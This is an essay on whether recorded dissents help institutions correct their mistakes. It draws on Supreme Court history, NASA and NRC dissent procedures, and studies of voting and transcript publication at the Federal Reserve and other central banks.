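# Do Recorded Dissents Help Institutions Correct Their Mistakes?

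## What counts as a recorded dissent and how to tell whether it helped

Many institutions record disagreement with their decisions. Judges publish dissenting opinions alongside the judgment, and central banks publish the names of committee members who voted against an interest rate decision. Some scientific panels print minority views, and some engineering agencies keep formal objections from their own staff. AI companies could do the same when they decide whether to release a model. A common argument for these records is that a written objection will help the institution notice if it is wrong and change course.

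Recorded dissents sometimes help institutions correct their mistakes, but less often than the famous cases suggest. Most lead to no visible change, and they seem to do best where a rule obliges somebody to investigate the objection and answer it. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reviewed the dissent channels of six federal agencies and found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy. POGO thought change was much more likely where an agency had to reach a conclusion on the objection than where it only had to make its leaders aware of it, but this was an informed judgement that POGO did not have the figures to test. Working out which figures would test it requires first defining what counts as a recorded dissent and what counts as helping.

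### What goes on the record

A recorded dissent is a disagreement with a decision, kept in a form others can consult later. An attributed dissent is one that names the person who disagreed.

Most disagreement is never formally recorded. NASA's governance policy (2023) gives a team member three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a "Formal Dissent". The dissenter must specifically ask the agency to record it. So an engineer who thinks a decision is mistaken but goes along with it leaves no formal record of the disagreement. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, by three NASA staff members (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), describes informal dissent as an everyday event that project teams should settle among themselves.

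The records compared here come from four kinds of institution:

- In appellate courts, a judge who disagrees with the outcome can publish an opinion that explains why.
- Central bank committees publish their votes, and their minutes summarise the discussion. Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, compiled the dissenting votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, from 1936 to 2013.
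- Expert assessments sometimes carry minority statements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change aims for consensus, and where consensus on a report fails, the IPCC's procedures require it to explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Its lead authors must also record valid scientific views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, according to slides published by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists.
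- Engineers and other technical staff can file formal objections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures, which it explains in NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*. A non-concurrence is an objection to a document still in draft. A differing professional opinion is an objection to a position that the agency has already established.

These records hold very different amounts of information. A bare vote shows that somebody disagreed. A judicial opinion also contains the argument, and a NASA Formal Dissent must include the facts both sides accept.

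### Correction, vindication and the meaning of "mistake"

Correction is easily confused with vindication. An institution corrects a decision when it changes it because it now judges it to have been mistaken. A dissenter is vindicated when later evidence favours them, whether or not the dissent led the institution to change anything.

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, objecting that the majority was reading an economic theory into the Constitution. The Court abandoned the *Lochner* doctrine in 1937 and 1938. But Krishnakumar (2000), in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, found that the justices first cited Holmes's dissent only in the late 1940s, after the change was complete, so the citations provide no evidence that the dissent caused the correction. Krishnakumar also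 describes progressive writers who promoted Holmes's approach in the 1920s and 1930s to change the Court's direction, and some of that work may have influenced the justices without being cited.

Both definitions lean on the word "mistake", which means something different in each institution.

Courts are the hardest case. In a separate opinion in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that he and his colleagues on the U.S. Supreme Court were "infallible only because we are final". Whenever one court reviews another, he reasoned, it reverses some percentage of the decisions because different judges see things differently. He thought a court above the Supreme Court would reverse a good share of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

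The history behind *Lochner* supports his point. In the 1870s Justice Stephen Field dissented when the Court upheld a state-created monopoly and the regulation of rates, arguing that the Constitution protected economic liberties. According to Krishnakumar, the *Lochner*-era Court effectively adopted Field's position. During the New Deal, the Court adopted Holmes's position instead. Field's dissents would therefore have counted as vindicated in 1910 but not in 1940.

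Judges also disagree about which reversals are corrections. When the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion-rights decision, in 2022, the majority called *Roe* "egregiously wrong from the start". The dissenters replied that only the Court's membership had changed, as Courthouse News reported. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 decision that had upheld a ban on sodomy. The *Lawrence* majority presented this as the correction of an error, writing that a dissent by Justice John Paul Stevens should have controlled the outcome in *Bowers* itself (quoted in Feldman, *Empirical SCOTUS*, 2019). But in an appendix to their 2022 dissent, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022) attributed the same reversal to developments in legal doctrine and a changed social understanding of sexuality. When a court reverses itself, an outsider can therefore safely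 say only that a later majority called the earlier decision wrong.

It is hard to tell whether a central bank set the wrong interest rate, even though the effects of rates can be measured, because nobody observes what inflation and unemployment would have been at the rate the dissenter wanted. And a committee that holds rates in March and raises them in June may be responding to new data rather than correcting a mistake.

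The word "mistake" comes closest to its ordinary meaning in scientific assessments, because later evidence can contradict a claim about the world. But a panel that called an event unlikely was not necessarily wrong if the event then happened.

In engineering, a failure is usually obvious, but a success is only weak evidence that the decision behind it was right. If managers wrongly accept a one-in-fifty chance of losing a spacecraft, the flight will still go well 49 times out of 50, and the engineer who objected will look wrong. Agencies can also be too cautious. If a nuclear regulator demands a needless repair, no accident will reveal the mistake.

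### Five ways a record could help

A record could do its work at several points, from the original decision to the inquiry after a disaster.

- It could make the decision more careful in the first place. People who know that a colleague's objection will stay on file have a reason to answer it properly. NASA builds some of this in, by making the two sides jointly set out their positions and reasons. When it works, the bad decision never happens and there is no correction to count.
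- The mere fact of a dissent could signal that a decision is likelier than most to be wrong. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?*, a study of the years when Alan Greenspan chaired the committee, gives a hint of this: *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* reports that dissents help to forecast later changes in the interest rate. (A later change need not mean that the earlier rate was an error.)
- Under some rules or habits, a dissent causes a decision to come up for examination again. Such a rule or habit is a review trigger. A NASA dissenter, for instance, can appeal from one level of management to the next, as far as the agency's Administrator.
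- The dissent could store an argument until somebody wants it. Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice, wrote in 1928 of an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day", a phrase that Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* quotes. The *Lawrence* majority used Stevens's dissent in just this way. The eventual user may sit in another institution: several members of Congress cited Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in a pay-discrimination case, Feldman notes, when they debated a bill to undo the ruling. That was not a correction by the Court, since Congress changed the statute and the justices did not change their minds.
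- After a failure, investigators could use the record to find out who warned of what, and where the warning stopped. In NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* the agency acknowledges mishaps in which people held technically sound views that decision-makers never heard. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 are the best-known example.

A record may serve one of these purposes and be useless for another. For example, a dissenting vote without reasons can be a good signal, but it contains no argument that could support a later reversal.

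### Why famous dissenters prove little

People who argue that dissent works usually cite dissenters who turned out to be right. Most such lists include Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes.

Well-known examples of dissent leave out the dissenters who turned out to be wrong. Justice James McReynolds claimed that a New Deal measure had destroyed the Constitution, as The New Republic recalls, but few people cite him when they argue that institutions should listen to their minorities. Researchers have seldom studied dissents as a whole, as the publisher of *When Dissents Matter* points out. The political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson are an exception. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* (2018), they examined 5,795 Supreme Court dissents written from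 1937 to 2014 and found that 923 of them, about 16%, had been cited in a non-negative way by at least one later majority opinion. The share that helped to overturn anything must be smaller, since a majority can cite a dissent without overturning a decision. Hinkle and Nelson also found that dissents with more negative emotional words and more unusual vocabulary had more influence on later cases, so people remember dissents partly for their style, which is not evidence that the dissents were right.

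Later courts may also rarely cite a dissent that proved right. Two justices dissented in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which held that free Black people could never become citizens. After the Civil War and a constitutional amendment repudiated the decision, later justices had little need of the dissents, and Krishnakumar's database search found only two Supreme Court cases that cited them. Other successful dissents are never recorded as dissents, because a draft that persuades enough colleagues becomes the majority opinion. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court dissents’ role in shaping our laws* quotes a remark that, as a result, "we see nothing but failed dissents".

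A list of dissenters also necessarily omits every error that nobody opposed. Those errors matter a great deal to an institution that hopes to use dissent to detect its mistakes.

Judging whether a dissent helped also requires asking what would have happened without it. In *Hepburn v. Griswold* the Supreme Court struck down the law that had made paper money legal tender. Justice Samuel Miller dissented, arguing that Congress could pass the law under its power to borrow money. The Court soon reopened the question and reversed itself on much the same ground, without citing Miller. It explained that a smaller bench had decided the first case. The published opinions don't show whether Miller's dissent influenced the new judges or whether they would have voted that way regardless. The lawyer David Cole, whom Feldman quotes, thinks that "the shifting tides of history" decide which dissents win.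 If he is right, some reversals would have come at about the same time without a recorded dissent.

Hindsight makes the record look more useful than it was. An investigator who reads the file after an accident already knows which objection mattered, but the managers who read it beforehand saw that objection among others that warned of problems that never occurred.

### A worked example

A list of dissenters who were proved right leaves out a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and someone dissents from 40% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones.

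| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 20 | 95 | 115 | 17.4% |
| Unopposed | 30 | 855 | 885 | 3.4% |
| All decisions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

Dissent is quite informative in this table, since an opposed decision is about five times as likely to be wrong as an unopposed one. Even so, 95 of the 115 opposed decisions were right, and 30 of the 50 errors had no dissenter. A history of vindicated dissenters would include only the 20 opposed decisions that were wrong.

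If the agency re-examined every opposed decision, it would find an error in roughly one review out of six, compared with one in twenty if it picked decisions at random. That is probably a good use of reviewers' time, but it would miss most of the errors.

How likely an opposed decision is to be wrong depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often decisions of that kind turn out wrong, or are reversed, whether or not anyone dissented. Suppose dissenters still oppose 40% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, but only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong. Then 4 of the 103 opposed decisions are wrong, or 3.9%. The dissenters are as discerning as before, but a reviewer who follows up their dissents will nearly always find no error. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026) counts 236 rulings out of 29,202 that overturned an earlier one, which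 is under 1%. That is a base rate of reversal; nobody knows the base rate of error, which may not be well defined if Jackson was right.

To fill in its own table, an institution would need a list of all its decisions of a given kind, including those nobody opposed. It would need to decide in advance what counts as an error, and choose judges who do not know which decisions drew a dissent. It would also need to review unopposed decisions as thoroughly as opposed ones. Suppose the agency in the example reviews all 115 opposed decisions but only a random tenth of the unopposed ones, and its reviewers never miss an error. They will find 20 errors among the opposed decisions and about 3 among the rest. Taken at face value, those counts imply that dissenters caught 20 of 23 errors, or 87%, when the true figure is 40%. The agency can correct the estimate by multiplying the 3 by ten, but only if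 it recorded how it chose the sample.

A study would also have to follow rulings for more than a decade to catch most reversals. Overturned Supreme Court rulings had stood for about 29 years on average, and by Pew Research Center's counts only 71 of 292 were overturned within ten years.

All this measures how well dissent signals a mistake. To learn whether recorded dissents cause corrections, the institution would have to log when and why each decision was changed, and whether the people who changed it had read the dissent. Better still, it could require review of a random half of its dissents and compare how many errors it corrects in each half.

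Outsiders can do almost none of this at present. The NRC has charted how many objections its staff file each year, which helps estimate how many decisions were opposed but does not show how many of those decisions were wrong. POGO found that many agencies do not publish even that. A low count is also hard to interpret, because some federal employees told the reviewers that they feared retaliation, while some former senior officials suggested that staff might feel comfortable disagreeing less formally.

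## Why people keep disagreement off the record, and what publication changes

A record can only help with the disagreements it contains, and many are never recorded. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) compares what FOMC members said they wanted with how they voted. Many members argued for one interest rate and then voted for another. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced differed from the committee's final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

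Someone who disagrees has to decide whether a formal dissent is worth writing. It might weaken the decision or persuade somebody later, and it can build the dissenter's reputation. But it takes time to write and may annoy colleagues whose support the dissenter will soon need.

### Why judges let disagreements go

In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (himself a federal appeals judge) call it "dissent aversion" when a judge disagrees with an opinion but goes along with it anyway. They tried to measure the drawbacks and benefits of dissenting in the federal courts of appeals, where three-judge panels normally hear cases.

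The sample contained 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, of which 80 drew a dissent. After controlling for the court's caseload, the type of case and whether the panel reversed the lower court, majority opinions were about 1,400 words longer when a judge dissented. Opinions without a dissent averaged about 3,400 words, so a dissent can mean a lot of extra work for a colleague, although hard cases probably produce both long opinions and dissents, which may account for some of the difference. The dissenters got little in return. Later opinions in the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80 dissents, while the majority opinions in those cases received about 13 citations each. A dissent does make the Supreme Court more likely to take a case, but the Court takes very few.

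Supreme Court justices dissent far more often. At least one did so in 62% of cases, against about 8% of the published appeals. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because nine people are less likely to be unanimous than three. Suppose each of *n* judges independently favours the same side with probability *p*, and *d* is their willingness to dissent when they disagree. The chance of at least one dissent is then

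*d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where the bracket is the chance that the judges disagree at all. If *p* is 0.9, the bracket comes to 27% for three judges and 61% for nine. A larger bench therefore roughly doubles the dissent rate, whereas the real gap is more than sevenfold. Epstein and colleagues call the remainder "powerful evidence" that appeals judges are more averse to dissent than justices are.

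That seems too strong, because the calculation assumes the same *p* in both courts. The Supreme Court chooses its own cases and tends to choose contentious ones. If *p* were 0.97 in ordinary appeals and 0.9 in the Supreme Court, the formula would give dissent rates of 9% and 61% even if no judge were averse to dissenting. Epstein and colleagues partly allow for this by using only published appeals, which are harder than average but probably not as hard as the Supreme Court's cases.

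Epstein and colleagues' evidence on workload is more convincing. Across 12 circuits from 1990 to 2006, a 10% rise in the caseload per judge went with a fall of about 7% in the dissent rate. They also expected judges on smaller courts to dissent less, because they sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. Larger circuits did have more dissents, but the split of the Fifth Circuit in the early 1980s counted against the goodwill theory, even though the dissent rate fell from 3.6% of cases to 1.7% after the court divided. Ten of its 25 judges had arrived only in 1980, so the court had been almost as small for most of the earlier period. When Epstein and colleagues looked at caseload and the number of judges together, only caseload had a detectable effect. Judges seem to have dissented less because they were busy rather than to preserve goodwill.

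Disagreement can also disappear between a first vote and the published opinion. Epstein and colleagues cite a study by Maltzman and Wahlbeck of the Supreme Court's 1969 to 1985 terms. When Justice Byron White first voted with the minority, he later joined the majority 22.5% of the time. He moved from the majority to the minority only 3.3% of the time. His colleagues may have persuaded him in some of those cases, but readers of the published opinions can't tell whether a justice changed his mind or gave up.

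The possibility of a dissent can do some good even if nobody writes one. A judge who can show that the majority has distorted the facts or the precedents can threaten to say so in public, and the majority may then compromise. Epstein and colleagues infer that published dissents usually come from judges who could not show such a distortion.

### The price of dissent at the Federal Reserve

Workload can't explain much of the silence on the FOMC, because voting no takes hardly any effort. A likelier explanation is the dissent penalty, meaning what a person loses by dissenting openly, such as later influence. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*. They used transcripts of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990, before the committee decided to publish its transcripts. About 18 people took part in each meeting, which gave 4,772 observations,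 each of one person at one meeting.

At least two research assistants read each transcript and noted which interest rate every speaker wanted and why. A third resolved discrepancies, and the economists made the final classifications. Staff briefings usually offered the committee three options, so the team could translate a remark such as "I would come out in favor of alternative C" into a number. If a speaker would have accepted anything within a range, they used the midpoint. They identified a preferred rate change for 3,008 of the 4,772 observations.

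On average, about 18% of participants ended the discussion wanting a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the one the committee chose, and about 10% were at least half a point away. Yet only 8% of votes were dissents. Being a full percentage point further away raised the probability of a dissent by only about 6 percentage points. Who chaired the committee often mattered more. Members were almost 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin, even after accounting for the size of their disagreement. So a run of unanimous votes may reflect who the Chair was more than whether the members agreed.

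Policy followed the Chair's preferences closely. Howes and colleagues calculated a "passthrough" for each role, meaning how far the committee's decision moved for each point of change that a person in that role wanted. It was 0.82 for the Chair, about 0.42 for the other governors, 0.39 for regional Federal Reserve bank presidents with a vote that year and 0.34 for those without one. The Chair's figure could be high because Chairs imposed their views, or because they listened to the discussion and then proposed what most people wanted. Iaryczower and colleagues say that the Chair's proposal generally did reflect the majority view.

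Howes and colleagues then checked whether passthrough was lower for members who had dissented at any of the previous four meetings, roughly four or five months. They report that each dissent reduced it by almost 20%, and that dissenters lost about one-third on average, since some dissented more than once. In the simplest version of the estimate, passthrough dropped from 0.42 to 0.28. A member's preference for a half-point rise would then go with an increase of about 0.21 points in normal times and 0.14 points after a dissent.

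Howes and colleagues lean towards the explanation that dissenters lose influence because the Chair punishes them. But they also suggest that members may dissent once they realise that they have lost the argument and will go on losing it, in which case the loss of influence leads to the dissent.

Or perhaps dissenters have unusual views, which the committee would have ignored anyway. To address this, Howes and colleagues controlled for how far each member's recent preferences had been from the average and from the nearest colleague's. They also gave each member a separate baseline, to allow for members having served when rates were moving differently. In the strictest version, the loss for someone who had recently dissented shrinks to about 27% and is no longer statistically significant. Even that version doesn't quite rule out this explanation, because the controls enter the regression as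 separate terms and so don't allow for the committee giving a member less weight for having unusual views.

A change of Chair would better test whether the Chair imposes the penalty. If so, dissenters should regain some influence when a new Chair arrives, especially if the two Chairs have similar views on interest rates. Howes and colleagues make the related prediction that dissents will become more frequent near the end of a Chair's term, when the Chair has less time left to punish dissenters.

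For now, it is fairly likely that dissenters had less influence after dissenting, but much less clear that they would have kept it by staying quiet. A mistaken belief that dissent is penalized would keep members quiet just as well as a correct one. Federal judges and Federal Reserve governors are also unusually secure, since judges have life tenure and a governor's full term lasts 14 years. An engineer whose manager decides on promotions probably has more to lose by dissenting.

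### What changed when the Fed published its transcripts

Publication adds an outside audience. The best evidence on its effects comes from the Federal Reserve. Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year lag and later extended the policy to new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

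The change makes a good natural experiment because most members neither expected nor chose it. The committee already published its votes, so the change exposed the discussion before them.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use it. They started from a model of "career concerns", in which committee members care what outsiders think of their ability and may therefore avoid standing out. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once described the temptation facing "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed". Meade and Stasavage compared the views members expressed at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, all chaired by Greenspan, with what he proposed. After 1993, members voiced disagreement with him less often.

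A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead because the economy changed too, and there may have been less to argue about in the mid-1990s. Iaryczower and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing governors with regional bank presidents, who faced the same national economy. Before the change in publication policy, governors differed from the Chair by at least a quarter of a point 29% of the time. That share then fell by about 10 percentage points, allowing for economic forecasts, while the presidents' share fell by only 2 to 4 points. A calmer economy would not easily explain why the governors changed so much more.

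Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the whole conversation. They followed the 19 members serving when the news broke, for four years on either side, and used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They analyzed two parts of the meeting separately. Members first gave their views of the economy, which they could prepare in advance. Greenspan then proposed a policy, and the others had to respond with less chance to prepare.

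| Average change per member | Discussing the economy | Discussing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −16% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

The policy discussion came to resemble a series of prepared speeches. Hansen and colleagues point out that some of this could be an artefact, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have cut small interjections. Their average figures also give Meade and Stasavage less support than one might expect. One of their measures, which used a member's choice of topics to predict whether he or she was disagreeing with Greenspan, hardly changed on average.

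They found a clearer pattern when they compared members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them most. Relative to experienced members, newcomers used more figures after 1993 and covered more topics when they discussed the economy, which suggests that they prepared more. When they discussed policy, they spoke up less often, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less of the language associated with dissent, which suggests that publication also made them more conformist.

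To compare the effects of conformity and better preparation, Hansen and colleagues scored members' influence based on whose topics other members went on to discuss, using a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. The newcomers' scores rose, especially for their influence on Greenspan. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

That is encouraging about the information reaching the committee, but less so about its ability to find its own mistakes. A well-prepared newcomer could have given Greenspan useful facts while no longer telling him that his proposal was wrong.

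Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how publication affected the quality of the advice. In their statistical model, a recommendation is correct if it favours tighter policy in a boom or looser policy in a recession. By their estimates, publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, with gains in recessions outweighing losses in booms. The main reason was that members held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. The result is encouraging but fragile, because nobody observes which policy was right at each meeting. The researchers had to infer it from their model, and a different model might give a different answer.

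Another worry is that publication moves the real argument somewhere else. Greenspan used to visit governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues checked whether such private conversations could account for their findings by looking only at the regional presidents, who mostly worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk to him in person, and the results got stronger. So the changes in the meeting room were probably real, but we can't tell from this how much frank disagreement among the governors moved to unrecorded conversations in their offices.

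### Assigning someone to disagree

If colleagues penalize sincere dissent, an institution could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal. Colleagues have little reason to resent someone for doing an assigned job, so the penalty should be small.

People seem to respond differently to an objection when they know the critic is playing a role. In laboratory experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups facing a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups facing a devil's advocate. In related work, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think up further arguments for the view they already held. These experiments measured the thinking a critic provoked, not whether anyone later reversed a bad decision, and the participants had no careers at stake. A real committee may hear no objection at all unless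 someone plays devil's advocate.

Assigned objections also make a poorer record. A sincere dissent is evidence of a mistake only if people oppose wrong decisions more often than right ones. A devil's advocate opposes every decision, so a later reader can't learn from the existence of the objection whether the decision was wrong. The argument itself may still be useful. But an institution that uses devil's advocates should label their objections, or later readers will have trouble picking out the sincere ones.

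### Names and delays

The studies of judges and the FOMC all concern identifiable people, so none of them tested what happens when institutions record dissents without names. Their results still suggest where anonymity would help and where it wouldn't.

The penalty that Howes and colleagues describe comes from people in the room, who know who objected, so removing the name from the published version would not prevent it. Anonymity is more likely to protect dissenters in a large organisation, where an engineer can send an objection to a reviewer without the manager learning who wrote it, though the technical details may still reveal the author.

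Naming dissenters also has benefits that would be lost with anonymity. The newcomers on the FOMC apparently prepared more carefully because outsiders could trace their words to them. When dissents are attributed, a reviewer can also ask the dissenter questions, and the institution can learn over the years whose objections tend to be right. A compromise is to give the name only to a reviewer who has no power over the dissenter's career.

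Delaying publication protects speakers less than one might expect. FOMC members knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years, and they still changed how they spoke. Careers last longer than five years, so members could still be working when the transcripts came out. Immediate publication might have had a larger effect, but the Fed has never published transcripts immediately, so we can't compare the two.

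Delay does help with some other problems. Greenspan worried, for example, that markets would react to hints about future policy. After five years those hints are out of date, but so are the objections. For a dissent to help correct a decision while it still matters, the people who can change the decision need to see the dissent immediately, even if the public has to wait.

What an institution publishes may matter as much as when it publishes. The Fed released whole conversations, including the questions and tentative ideas people raise before settling on a view, and the number of questions in the policy discussion fell by more than a quarter. An institution could instead keep the conversation private and publish a short signed statement from anyone who still disagrees at the end. Dissenters would be just as exposed, but newcomers could ask naive questions without worrying about how those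 questions would read five years later.

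## What central bank votes reveal about later policy

FOMC members leave much of their disagreement out of the official vote. The dissents they do record could still be useful if a split committee is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one. Central banks are a good place to test this because their committees make the same kind of decision every few weeks and many publish every vote. Researchers can compare all the split votes with all the unanimous ones instead of studying only famous dissenters.

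### Why a split vote carries information

Suppose a committee of *n* members has to choose between two options, and before anyone votes each is equally likely to be right. Each member picks the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *k* members end up in the minority. If the majority is right, then *n* − *k* people judged correctly and *k* did not. If the majority is wrong, it is the other way round. Comparing how likely those two situations are gives the chance that the majority is right:

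*p*ⁿ⁻²ᵏ / [*p*ⁿ⁻²ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²ᵏ]

The exponent, *n* − 2*k*, is the margin of the vote. With nine members who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time after a 5–4 vote, 88% after a 7–2 vote and 97% after a 9–0 vote. In the 5–4 case, four votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is no more likely to be right than a single member.

These figures depend heavily on how accurate the members are. If each member is right only 55% of the time, a 7–2 majority is right 73% of the time.

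The calculation also assumes that members reach their views separately, but in practice they read the same staff forecasts. If all nine simply followed the forecast, a 9–0 vote would be no more informative than a single opinion. Suppose everyone follows the staff, who are also right 60% of the time, at one meeting in ten, and members judge independently at the other nine. Nine independent members would agree unanimously only about 1% of the time, so most 9–0 votes would come from the meetings at which everyone followed the staff. The majority would then be right after only about 63% of unanimous votes. It would still be right after 88% of 7–2 votes, which in this example can happen only when members judge independently. So on a committee whose members tend to follow one source, a vote with a couple of dissents may be better evidence for the decision than a unanimous one.

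### Using votes to predict the next rate change

Dissenters can disagree with a committee's interest rate by a little or a lot, so researchers usually measure the size of the disagreement. Voting skew is the average rate that members voted for, minus the rate the committee adopted. If a nine-member committee holds its rate at 4% and two members vote for 4.25%, the average vote is about 4.06% and the skew is about +0.06 percentage points. A positive skew means the minority wanted a higher rate.

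Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) used this measure to study the Bank of England's votes from 1997 to 2002. The basic regression is

next rate change = *a* + *b* × skew + *c* × last rate change + error

The equation includes the last change because central banks tend to move in a series of small steps, so one rise often follows another. If *b* is positive, the votes help to predict the next decision even after allowing for this pattern. Gerlach-Kristen found that they did, and that the result held after accounting for several measures of what financial markets already expected.

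Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks’ Voting Records and Future Policy*, repeated the exercise for the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the UK. Most of their data came from the decade before 2009, with about 40 observations for Hungary and 142 for the UK. They used an ordered probit, a type of regression that estimates the chances of each of a few outcomes, here ranging from a large cut to a large rise. The coefficient on skew was positive and statistically significant in all five countries, with estimates of roughly 0.3 to 1.7. (These are shifts in an underlying score, so they can't be read as percentage points of interest.)

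As a simpler check, they also took meetings at which the rate stayed the same but at least a quarter of the board voted for a move in one direction, and counted how often the bank made that move at its next meeting. The table shows those results beside figures for split votes and unchanged rates from a longer version of the paper by Horváth and colleagues (2010).

| | Meetings with a split vote | Meetings with no rate change | Large dissents followed by the move dissenters wanted |
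|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 46% | 66% | 71% |
| Hungary | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| Poland | 46% | 61% | 64% |
| Sweden | 19% | 62% | 80% |
| UK | 59% | 69% | 54% |

Horváth and colleagues compare the last column with 50%, which understates how good the British result is. The Bank of England changed its rate in either direction at only 31% of meetings, so a signal that correctly predicts a move in a particular direction 54% of the time is quite good.

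Votes might predict policy changes that traders already expect, and so provide no new information. To test this, Horváth and colleagues controlled for the gap between 12-month and 3-month interbank rates, measured the day before the bank released its votes. This gap widens when traders expect rates to rise. Skew still helped to predict the next policy change in every country, so the votes contained information that this measure of market expectations did not.

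In two of the countries, votes helped predict policy even though they were published late or without names. Poland released its votes 6 to 12 weeks after each meeting, too late for markets to use them before the next decision. Adding skew to the Polish regression still raised a measure of its fit from 0.23 to 0.33. This result makes it unlikely that dissents predict policy only because markets react to them and then influence the central bank. For several years, the Czech central bank published how many members had voted each way without naming them, and those counts also predicted policy. A central bank that worries about exposing its members can therefore withhold their names without losing the information votes give about later policy.

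### When the signal should work

The 2010 version of the paper includes a model that helps explain why dissents predict later policy. In the model, the best interest rate drifts over time and nobody observes it directly. Each member gets a noisy signal of that rate, the chair proposes a rate, and the committee votes on whether to adopt the proposal or keep the old rate. Horváth and colleagues simulated 101 histories of 100 meetings each under each set of assumptions.

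Suppose the best rate has just risen. If the chair notices and proposes an increase but a majority votes it down, the minority's votes produce a positive skew. The rate is now too low, and the committee will probably raise it once more members have noticed. If the committee accepts the increase, some members may still vote for the old rate, which produces a negative skew. But the new rate is about right, so the next change is as likely to be up as down. In this model, dissents are a better warning when the committee has left the rate alone than when it has changed it.

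The signal depends on two conditions. First, members must be uncertain about the best rate, because if they knew it, they would set it and any dissent would be meaningless. Too much noise, or an economy that changes too fast, can also hide the signal, though a larger committee helps. Second, members must vote fairly independently. Horváth and colleagues found that votes were less informative when they modelled members as deferring to a chair they think is better informed, and when the chair finds out beforehand what most members will accept and proposes that.

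The study concludes that all six central banks it examined, including the Federal Reserve, behave most like the version with independent voting. This is a little surprising for the FOMC, because its decisions have closely followed the Chair's preferences.

### Votes and hidden disagreement at the Federal Reserve

The most detailed study of the FOMC is *Is the U.S. Fed Voting Record Informative about Future Monetary Policy?* (Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal, 2012). It covers 74 meetings under Alan Greenspan, from August 1987 to December 1996. Its "votes" are the interest rates members said they wanted, which other researchers had taken from the transcripts. The data therefore include the preferences of members who argued for a different rate and then voted with Greenspan.

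The coefficient on skew was 12.25. If a rate rise at the next meeting would otherwise have a 20% chance, and two of twelve voting members wanted a rate a quarter of a point higher, the estimate implies that the chance would rise to about 37%. At the time, the committee also issued an official hint about which way it was leaning. Adding this hint to the regression lowered the coefficient to 9.19, which would put the chance at about 32%, so members' preferences added some information to the committee's own guidance. The minutes came out only after the next meeting, and Horváth and colleagues did not control for market expectations.

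The preferences of regional bank presidents who had no vote that year did not help to predict policy. They differed from Greenspan's by only 0.07 percentage points on average, compared with 0.20 for voting members, so they gave less information beyond what his own preferences already showed.

Unlike the transcripts, the minutes now appear three weeks after each meeting. In *Agree to Disagree*, Tsang and Yang (2025) tried to detect disagreement in the minutes that did not show up in the votes. They trained a language model on what voting members said at 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018. The model learned to predict who would vote no by comparing each member's words with the Chair's, then scored every member from 0 (strong support) to 1 (substantial opposition). One example of disagreement missing from the votes came in May 1998, when Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed expressed concern about inflation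 and proposed a less accommodating policy, then voted to leave rates unchanged.

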